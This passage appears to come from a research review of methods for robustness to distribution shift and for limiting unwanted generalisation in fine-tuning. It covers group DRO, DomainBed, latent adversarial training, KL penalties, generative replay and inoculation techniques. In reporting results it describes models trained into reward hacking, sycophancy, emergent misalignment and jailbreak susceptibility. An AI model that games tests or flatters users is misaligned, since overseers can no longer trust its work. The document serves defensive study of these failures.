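| Plain training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
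| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap between plain training and group DRO, ranging from about half on MultiNLI to nearly all on CivilComments. Plain training does better on Waterbirds here than in the earlier experiments because Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy.

That choice requires a validation set with group labels, and the method depends heavily on those labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small, since 119 labelled images were enough on Waterbirds, but a developer must already know which cue to worry about to label them by group.

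The three methods therefore need different things in addition to ordinary labelled examples:

| Method | For training | For choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every example | A validation set with group labels |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The environment of every example, and environments that differ | A rule for setting the penalty, such as accuracy in one chosen environment |
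| Just Train Twice | Nothing more | A validation set with group labels |

### Preparing for everything near the training data

Training can also do without named groups and instead minimise the highest expected loss over all distributions within some distance of the training data. One simple version, called conditional value at risk, minimises the average loss on the fraction α of training examples with the highest current loss. This covers every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, even if no one has identified that group.

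Most of the distributions in such a set will never occur, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that preparing for implausible ones can make a model too pessimistic. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, conditional value at risk reached 75.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, only slightly more than plain training. The hardest examples changed constantly during training, and waterbirds on land made up 1% to 10% of them, compared with 19% of the fixed error set in Just Train Twice.

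For language models, researchers have applied the same idea to hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains on them, so it covers only the kinds of failure the search can find. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that a network's middle layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them may trigger a failure even if nobody knows an input that would.

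*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested this on image classification, text classification and text generation. The method could make models more robust to new kinds of attack and to trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, without examples of the inputs that elicit them. But the paper also reports cases where training for robustness made models more vulnerable to new kinds of failure.

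Later work often uses a targeted version, which *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes in detail. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless reply *y* and a harmful reply *ỹ*. If δ is the perturbation added to the activations, the objective is:

minimise over θ: the maximum over ‖δ‖ < 6 of [L(*y*, δ) − L(*ỹ*, δ)]

L(*y*, δ) is high when the model perturbed by δ is unlikely to give the reply *y*. In each round, the developer takes 16 small steps to find a perturbation that makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely, then updates an adapter so that the model gives the harmless reply despite the perturbation. This version needs examples of the harmful behaviour, but not of the prompts that would cause it in use.

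Three successors change what the method costs or what it trains on:

- *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) replaces the search with random noise in selected layers. It trains for only 20 steps and then blends the result with the original model to preserve its general abilities.
- *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the cost of both the search and the defence, and reports a better balance between robustness and efficiency.
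- *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a model to disagree with undesirable statements from a personality questionnaire while the perturbation pushes it to agree. The training data then contain no harmful requests at all.

All of these methods assume that failures in deployment resemble small changes to the activations seen in training. The developer chooses the limit on the perturbation's size, such as 6, and a new situation could easily move the activations beyond that limit or in a direction the search never tried.

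### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation and reported that most improved on plain training. But they had used different networks and datasets, and often did not say how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, and used it to compare nine algorithms under equal conditions, with results that changed how researchers judged the field.

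DomainBed has seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are variants of MNIST. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain objects in different styles, such as photographs and drawings. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from different camera traps. For each dataset, the researchers hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

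They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside some examples from each training environment and picks the model that does best on them. It assumes that the target resembles the training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains without one of the training environments, tests on it, and repeats this for each of them. It assumes that the target is another draw from the same population of environments.
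- **Oracle selection** picks the model that does best on examples from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, since a developer would not have those examples.

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent.

| Algorithm | What it does | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Minimises average error | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
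| IRM | Looks for features with the same best classifier everywhere | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to environments with larger errors | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of examples from different environments | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | Practises generalising from some training environments to others | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | Matches the means and covariances of features across environments | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
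| MMD | Matches whole feature distributions across environments | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | Learns features that do not reveal the environment | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | Does the same separately for each label | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No algorithm beat plain training by even one percentage point under any of the model-selection rules. The choice of rule mattered more than the choice of algorithm. For plain training, switching from leave-one-domain-out to training-domain validation raised accuracy by 3.2 points.

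Plain training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for four of the datasets, for example scoring 85.7% on PACS against 84.5%. They suspect the reasons were a larger network, more varied image augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They add that other methods might improve with the same techniques. But in their own comparison, where every algorithm used those techniques, the other methods no longer had an advantage over plain training.

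"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Choosing settings is a learning problem and, like training, requires an assumption about the target distribution.

### Whether the benchmarks contained the right shift

Defenders of these methods reply that most of DomainBed does not test the problem they were designed for. IRM is meant for cases in which the relation between a cue and the label changes across environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that this clearly happens in only one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST. In the other six, the environment changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels.

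On Colored MNIST, IRM did much better than plain training under oracle selection, scoring 70.2% against 58.5%. No other algorithm scored above 63.4%, which gives the defenders some support. These figures are averaged over hiding each of the three environments in turn, so they are not comparable with the accuracies given earlier for the hardest one.

The advantage disappears when the developer can't use target data to choose settings. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. With leave-one-domain-out validation, IRM scored 36.3% and plain training 34.2%, both worse than guessing. Training-domain validation favours models that use colour, so it tends to rule out the settings that make IRM ignore colour. IRM can also reduce accuracy where the relation does not change. Averaged over the other six datasets, it was 1.8 points behind plain training even under oracle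 selection.

The results on Waterbirds and CelebA support the defenders more strongly, because the gains are large and the shift is the kind the methods were designed to handle. But the test images come from the same groups as the training images, and the researchers used group labels to choose their settings. The methods work well when a developer knows which cue is unreliable and has at least a few examples in which it misleads. DomainBed shows that little of the advantage remains without that knowledge.

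### Newer ways to supply the missing knowledge

Most work since then has looked for cheaper substitutes for environment and group labels. The order in which data were collected is one candidate. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, trains a model to predict well from features that seem not to change over the course of data collection:

minimise over Φ and *f*: the average loss of *f*(Φ(*x*)), where the sequence of features Φ(*x*₁), Φ(*x*₂), … must not trigger a detector of distribution shift

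The detector ranks how unusual each new example's features are compared with the earlier ones, and keeps a running score designed to rise when these ranks are not evenly spread. If nothing has changed, the score stays the same on average, but after a shift it grows quickly. Training penalises high scores, so the model learns features that hide the shift. For a task like Colored MNIST, the detector compares only examples with the same label.

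In Majumdar's version of Colored MNIST, colour matched the label in 90% of the first half of the training data, 60% of the second half and 10% of the test data. His method performed about as well as IRM, even though IRM was given the point where the change occurred. This version is easier than the original because colour matches the label in 75% of the training data overall, no more often than shape does, compared with 85% in the original.

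A second task had two numerical inputs, one of which became gradually less reliable during training, so IRM had no separate environments to use. The main experiment came close to the best possible accuracy of 75%. But in a separate test of different settings, average accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%, and was 63% with the settings listed for the main experiment. A developer without target data would have no direct way to find the better settings.

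Majumdar also explains when the method should fail. In a robot task, the blue and green components of the table and bowl colours varied during training, but the red component did not. A model could filter out the blue and green variation and still fail when the amount of red changes.

A developer who knows which cue is spurious can specify it more directly, with pairs of examples that differ only in that cue, such as the same digit in red and in green. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) trains on such pairs. Each training step first updates the model to make its internal representations of the two examples more alike, then updates it to improve its performance on the task. The method shrinks the second update when the model gives different answers to too many pairs. The pairs often amount to less than 3% of the training data. Unlike Just Train Twice, this method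 can work even if the cue matches the label in every training example, because the pairs supply the missing counterexamples.

Image generators can now produce such counterexamples in large numbers. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut the object out of each training image and had a generator draw four new backgrounds for it, such as a lake or a forest. They trained a network to represent all versions of an object similarly, then trained it to classify with group DRO. The table shows accuracy on the worst group for this method and some of the methods they compared it with. MetaShift and NICO++ are other image datasets in which an object's context is misleading.

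| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Retraining only the last layer on balanced data | Validation | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Recombining parts of existing images | Validation | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Generated backgrounds | Training and validation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

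These are large improvements over plain training, but the gain over the best alternative is only 0.1 points on Waterbirds and NICO++, well within the variation between runs, and 3.4 points on MetaShift. When Yadav and colleagues used the extra images without the step that makes representations alike, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%. The method also depends on someone deciding that the background is irrelevant, which is right for recognising birds but would be wrong for recognising habitats.

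Some robustness may be possible without these methods. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that models trained the ordinary way relied less on spurious cues when training changed their weights in larger steps. This held across many datasets and types of network. They attribute it partly to the model making confident mistakes on the few examples where the cue is misleading, which gives those examples a strong influence on training.

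This needs no group labels, but it does need those few examples. Barsbey and colleagues also studied tasks in which the intended feature predicts the training labels perfectly, unlike the shapes in the original Colored MNIST. The developer still has to choose the step size. In Barsbey and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, colour was misleading in 2.5% of the training images, so a model that used only colour would score 97.5% on a validation set drawn from the same data.

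## Limiting how far fine-tuning changes a model

The methods in the previous section need either several training environments or someone who knows which cue will fail. A company that fine-tunes a language model often has neither, but it starts with a model that already behaves well on most inputs, including many that nobody on the project has thought of. The developer therefore only has to preserve this good behaviour during fine-tuning, not teach it on the target distribution.

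There is some evidence that fine-tuning does less damage when it changes the model less. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared fine-tuning on examples to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. With either method, the difference between the old and new models' outputs on the new task predicted how much of its earlier abilities the model lost. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52, and some models that changed more lost less.

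### A penalty for changing the answers

The most direct method adds a penalty to the training objective. With θ again for the model's weights, the developer solves:

minimise over θ: L(θ) + λ · (average over generic inputs *x* of D(*x*))

L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuning examples. D(*x*) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's replies to *x* have moved from the original model's:

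D(*x*) = Σ over replies *y* of p₀(*y* | *x*) · log [p₀(*y* | *x*) / p_θ(*y* | *x*)]

Here p₀ is the original model's probability of giving a reply and p_θ is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the original model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and complies otherwise. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate to 89%, the divergence is about 0.0005. If it lowers the rate to 50%, the divergence is about 0.37, which is hundreds of times larger. Small changes therefore add almost nothing to the loss. The weight λ sets how much task performance the developer will give up to avoid larger changes. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very high value keeps the model almost unchanged on the generic inputs.

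The developer needs the original model and a collection of inputs, but no correct answers, because the original model's outputs take their place. *Two to Tango* (2026) describes a version of its method for developers who have safety-related prompts but no safe replies. Training an adapter avoids the need to store a second copy of the model, since switching the adapter off gives the original back.

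In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to prevent harmful behaviour on other subjects. Mixing about 300 examples of good behaviour into the training data did not help. Giving those examples more weight helped, but reduced what the model learned from the medical data. A divergence penalty on the same examples gave one of the two best trade-offs among the methods they tested.

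A second experiment trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the training data proposed an answer, the answer was right and the assistant confirmed it. The model then began to confirm wrong answers too, including answers about capital cities and medicine. For questions about greatest common divisors, only protective examples on that same topic stopped this. A penalty seems to protect mainly the kinds of input it covers and others close to them, which is a reason to use a broad collection of protective examples when the target distribution is unknown.

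Some researchers compute the penalty on the fine-tuning examples instead, so they need no generic inputs. Kaczér and colleagues did this with four sets of bad answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in single runs.

| Fine-tuning data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
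| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Bad security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

Penalizing changes to the models' outputs during fine-tuning removed about nine tenths of the misalignment on general questions, but the models also learned less of what the data taught. Penalizing changes to their internal activations instead had almost no effect.

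The timing of the penalty may matter too. A model fine-tuned on another model's outputs can pick up that model's traits even if the outputs seem unrelated to them, which is called subliminal learning. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, instructed models to favour a particular animal and had them solve maths problems. They removed any solutions that mentioned the animal, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the models on the rest. The probability that a copy named the animal as its favourite rose by an average of 3.32 percentage points. With a penalty that was strong in the first of three passes through the data and then faded to zero, it rose by 0.85 points. Accuracy on maths problems improved almost as much as without the penalty, by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Penalties that were strongest late in training worked less well,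 probably because the models had already picked up the trait.

### Generative replay

Another way to preserve good behaviour is to keep training on the data that produced it. But developers rarely publish their alignment data, even when they publish the model, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model cannot reuse them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model write a substitute, a technique called generative replay:

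1. Prompt the original model to write safety-related requests, then have it answer them.
2. Discard requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off the subject.
3. Use a guard model to find unsafe answers, and replace these with safe ones.
4. Fine-tune on a mixture of 10% replay data and 90% task data.

Without the third step, this method is nearly the same as a divergence penalty. If replies *y* come from the original model, the average of −log p_θ(*y* | *x*) equals D(*x*) plus a term that does not depend on θ, so minimising one minimises the other. The share *r* of replay data sets the penalty's weight, λ = *r* / (1 − *r*), which is about 0.11 for a share of 10%. In practice, replay uses a limited sample of replies, whereas the penalty can compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next word.

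After fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as school mathematics, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.28% of the test requests on average. Replay reduced this to 0.58%, with little effect on task accuracy. OLMo 2's original alignment data are public, so Fang and colleagues could compare them with the substitute data used in replay. The rate of unsafe answers was 0.50% with the substitute data and 0.60% with the original data. The public safety dataset BeaverTails raised Llama 3's rate to 31.60%.

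However, most of the gain for Llama 3 came from correcting unsafe answers, so it depended on the guard model's judgement of which answers were unsafe. With the filtered requests and the model's own uncorrected answers, the rate was still 5.99%. More replay could also make the model less safe. On one set of jailbreak prompts, raising the replay share from 10% to 30% increased Llama 3's unsafe answers from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on mathematics.

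### Rates that lie on a line

Most fine-tuning already somewhat limits how much the model changes, for example through a low learning rate (the size of each training step) or a small adapter. To test whether these limits reduce the spread of a behaviour, one has to compare how often it occurs outside the training domain with how often it occurs inside, because a model that has learned less of everything will also look safer outside the domain.

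Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) had made this comparison for classifiers in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and found that, for many shifts, accuracy on the training distribution almost determined accuracy on the new one. The relation is close to a straight line after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution falls, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Changing the training settings, the length of training or the number of examples moved models along the same line.

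The relation does not always hold. On the tumour slides from *WILDS*, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that in datasets with spurious cues, the relation stayed curved after the transform. Other researchers have questioned whether benchmarks that show a clear linear relation test the right kind of shift.

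Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for the same pattern in unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families, on answers that showed one of two traits. Some models learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and the researchers tested them on the other of those subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. Others learned sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, from legal or medical questions. Another language model judged how often the answers showed the trait. For each pair of domains, the researchers fitted the line

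Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, α is the intercept and β is the slope. In the main comparison, which pooled the five models for each of 14 pairs of domains, R² was at least 0.9 in every pair. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so models of different sizes and designs lay on nearly the same line.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested prediction, which is harder than fitting. They left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four, and used it to predict the missing model's rates outside the training domain. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests for unsafe advice, R² was negative, which means the line did worse than guessing the missing model's average. Some of the worst scores came from cases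 where the rates outside the domain hardly varied.

A more basic limitation for a developer without target data is that fitting the line requires measuring behaviour in both domains. The line can then predict how a new model will behave in a second domain that has already been tested, but it does not give the slope for an untested one.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. The main judge classed 25.4% of a large set of answers as unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the scoring rules from the original emergent misalignment study. The lines appeared with both scoring methods.

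### Why ordinary settings hardly change the slope

Changing the learning rate, weight decay (which keeps the weights small) or adapter rank (the size of the adapter) mostly moved models along the line. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for different adapter ranks were within 0.13 of the slope for full fine-tuning, and varying the weight decay changed a slope by at most 0.13. A developer who used these settings to reduce unsafe home-repair advice would mostly do so by making the model learn less from the medical data.

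A likely reason is that these settings control how much the model changes but leave every layer free to change. Nothing in the training data separates "give unsafe medical advice" from "give unsafe advice", so a weaker setting produces less of the same general change. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become misaligned in general than in one domain only. If so, keeping the change small does not favour the narrow behaviour.

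Mukherjee and colleagues did not test a divergence penalty, which may work differently. In the medical results above, the penalty lowered misalignment in the training domain from 51.73% to 35.77%. If the two rates had followed a line with a slope of 1, which is steeper than most of the lines measured for unsafe advice, misalignment on general questions would have fallen from 19.75% to about 10%. It actually fell to 1.58%. This suggests that the penalty did more than weaken learning, but the comparison rests on two single runs, and their test questions differed from those used to fit the lines.

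Early stopping is harder to judge. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, saving the open models at regular intervals. In the seven runs with significant emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became detectable. This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that shorter training only moves a model down the line. But they compared one to three passes through the data, while Schreiber and Goldstein stopped within the first pass. The models that became misaligned in every run were also far larger, with more than 200 billion parameters.

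To find when to stop fine-tuning, Schreiber and Goldstein tested each saved version of the model on prompts about eight kinds of misalignment. Developers can test this way only for failures they have thought of. Stopping at a fixed early step would avoid the need for these tests, but the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 out of about 40.

### Training only the late layers

The choice of which layers to train did change the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time, with the rest of the model fixed. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. For sycophancy, the choice had no such effect. The lines for both sets of layers were close to the diagonal, meaning that a model that flattered users about the law did so about as often on other subjects.

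From medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. To see what this means in percentages, suppose that both lines have an intercept of −1 and that 84% of the model's medical answers are unsafe. The probit of 84% is about 1:

- First three layers: −1 + 0.63 × 1 = −0.63 + 0.26 = −0.37, which corresponds to about 36% unsafe answers on home repairs.
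- Last three layers: −1 + 0.37 × 1 = −0.63, which corresponds to about 26%.

At an in-domain rate of 50%, the probit is 0 and both lines give a rate of 16% on home repairs. Below 50%, the last three layers would do worse in this example. If 16% of medical answers were unsafe, the rates on home repairs would be about 5% for the first three layers and 9% for the last three.

Real intercepts differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared runs whose rates of unsafe answers in the training domain were within two percentage points of each other. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the late layers lowered the rate outside that domain by a median of only 1.95 points. The median reduction was 28 points when both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain. Late-layer training therefore helps most when the model has thoroughly learned to give unsafe answers.

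These figures compare training late layers with training early ones. A developer would normally train all the layers, and the advantage of training only late layers over doing that is often smaller. In OLMo 3, for example, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three. Nobody knows why depth matters. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the model's activations has the most effect in the middle layers, and the slope does not similarly decline with depth. Freezing layers also worked less well against subliminal learning. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that it only partly reduced the unwanted trait, and that freezing more layers lowered accuracy in mathematics further.

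### When the wanted behaviour should spread too

The main objection to all these limits is that they restrict good generalisation as well as bad. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tests hide this problem. If the aim is a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise unchanged, anything that restricts generalisation will look good. But developers usually want a model to apply a new skill widely.

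One test fine-tuned a model on harmful advice written in French. The model was supposed to learn to answer every prompt in French without becoming harmful. A penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary English chat prompts discourages both the French and the harmfulness, since the original model would have answered harmlessly in English. It is not surprising that the penalty ranked last among the existing methods across the nine setups.

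A penalty can prevent a model from learning the task. Kaczér and colleagues created algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division exchanged meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed symbols, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0% to 1%. But the model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it barely knew, reaching 44.6% accuracy with the penalty and 41.6% without. The algebra task requires answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, and this penalty applied to the training examples. A penalty on generic inputs unrelated to the task would probably interfere less, though it would still oppose any desired change in the model's behavior on those inputs.

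Late-layer training may have a similar drawback. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers also gave shallower slopes for accuracy on other kinds of text and in other languages, where a developer would want as much transfer as possible.

The objection is much weaker when a developer wants only a narrow skill. A model fine-tuned to fill in one company's forms doesn't need to answer other questions differently. Azarbal and colleagues give the example of a model that manages workers, which might need to be somewhat power-seeking in that role but should not be elsewhere. For such uses, the developer wants the model to stay unchanged outside the task, and the generic inputs need only represent inputs outside the task.

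A developer can also try to restrict only the harmful part of the change. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour, then penalises increases in those features during fine-tuning. Across six fine-tuning domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the task. The misalignment returned after prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. The developer must also know which behaviour to look for, whereas a penalty on generic inputs can protect against unanticipated changes.

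## Supplying the unwanted trait during training

A developer who can name the unwanted trait can supply it during training and remove it afterwards. This is more selective than penalising every change to the model's answers. The aim is to keep fine-tuning from building the trait into the weights, so the developer does not need to know which inputs the model will receive in use.

The idea relies on the fact that training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. If the model gives the next word of a training reply a probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, and training pushes up that word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose the replies are in Spanish and capital letters, and the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1%. The push is then 0.99. If the prompt tells the model to answer in Spanish, the probability might be 90% and the push only 0.10, so the model has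 little left to learn about speaking Spanish. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still learns to use them.

### Inoculation prompting

Two teams developed the simplest version, inoculation prompting, independently in 2025:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait.
2. Add it to the training prompts, and leave the replies as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
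4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to short maths problems, all written in Spanish and capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned to use both in ordinary conversations. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often used capitals, though less than it did without the instruction. A smaller Qwen model did not show this reduction in capitals.

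Another of their experiments supports the explanation in terms of probability. They taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish replies in capitals with the prompt "You are Bob." This worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The same test with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment. They tested three datasets: insecure code, replies that exploit the way a task is scored, and unusual tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers to general questions in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

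In the other paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of flawed training data. One set taught reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. Its coding solutions returned the expected answer for one visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of the four instructions the researchers tried, a model trained only on these solutions wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, probably because it still learned code syntax and how to follow instructions.

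Another of the four datasets contained a spurious cue. In its training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a high rating and all others had a low one, while the test data reversed this pattern. Training with an instruction to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue. Group DRO could not have done this, because the training data contained no examples that broke the pattern. However, the developer had to know about the cue, as with most of the methods for learning from several environments.

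Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction usually works better if it brings out more of the trait before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five tests. The fifth used a base model, which has not learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts made it reward hack. Developers can therefore compare instructions without fine-tuning a model on each one, but the comparison is not reliable. On a task about agreeing with users, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

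### Preventative steering

Preventative steering supplies the trait through the model's activations instead of its prompt. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite.
2. Run the model on both sets, average its activations at one layer over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. This gives a vector *v*, which points towards the trait.
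3. During fine-tuning, replace that layer's activations *h* with *h* + ε*v*, where ε sets the strength.
4. Stop adding the vector when the model is in use.

Grant and colleagues compared this steering method with inoculation prompting by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers. Another model scored the results for evil from 0 to 100. To make the comparison fair, they first trained on a version of the data in capital letters and chose settings where each method blocked about half of the capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an evil score of 91.9, steering gave 37.5, and inoculation prompting gave 31.5. Stronger settings prevented nearly all the evil answers but also stopped the model from learning the capitals.

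An unrelated vector or prompt barely helped. Random vectors of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and prompts made of random sentences left 97%. This counts against the idea that any difference between training and use is enough to keep a trait from carrying over.

But the two methods work somewhat differently. The instruction lowers the model's loss on the evil answers, as the simple explanation predicts, while steering at the strengths that protect the model can raise it. This is probably because the vector pushes the activations further than the evil answers require. Training then corrects the excess by moving the weights away from the trait, and this correction remains after the developer removes the vector. Grant and colleagues found that steering did reverse the direction of training along *v*, but cancelling this part of the update only weakened the protection.

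This difference matters if the model already has the trait. When Grant and colleagues continued training a strongly evil model on evil answers, steering reduced its score by 61.0 points compared with continued training alone. Inoculation with three alternating prompts reduced it by 0.7 points.

Steering can also have unintended effects on behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers or on answers with invented facts. Even at the highest strength, steering left the tendency to invent facts at 70% or more in every model, but it made the models refuse harmful requests much more often. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the share of attacks that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Steering against sycophancy, however, raised that share in a Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores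 on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so testing capabilities alone would have missed both effects. Each result comes from a single run.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires the same kind of knowledge but uses it in the opposite way. It removes the trait from the activations during training, so that the model has to fit the data without it. Riché and colleagues describe the steps:

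1. Compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the same text, and find the main directions in which they differ.
2. For each direction, have a person or another model read the passages that activate it most, and keep the directions that represent the unwanted trait.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing these directions from its activations at the chosen layers.
4. Stop removing them when the model is in use.

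The third step replaces the activations *h* with *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*, where the columns of the matrix *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first axis, the result is (0, 4). The removal also applies when computing training updates, so the new adapter cannot use the trait's directions at those layers.

The second step is the hardest, because directions learned from mixed data can combine the wanted and unwanted traits. Riché and colleagues avoided this mixing in their version by taking the directions from a model that had learned only the unwanted trait. They kept up to five directions at each of three layers.

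### Inoculation adapters

A prompt can supply a trait only if the model is able and willing to follow it. Riché and colleagues therefore proposed inoculation adapters, which teach the model the trait first:

1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it to the original model and freeze it.
3. Add a second adapter and train it on the task data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
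4. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

Two other tested variants add gates, which are small trainable functions that adjust the adapters for each word. In the gated version, the gate can weaken the frozen adapter where the trait is not needed. In the complementary version, the gate multiplies the frozen adapter's contribution by *g*, a number between 0 and 1, and the task adapter's by 1 − *g*.

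| Method | What happens during fine-tuning | What the developer prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction asks for the trait | Wording that makes the model show the trait |
| Preventative steering | A vector pushes activations towards the trait | Replies with the trait and with its opposite |
| Concept ablation | A projection removes the trait's directions | A model that has learned the trait, and a judge to pick out the directions |
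| Inoculation adapters | A frozen adapter produces the trait | Examples of the trait |

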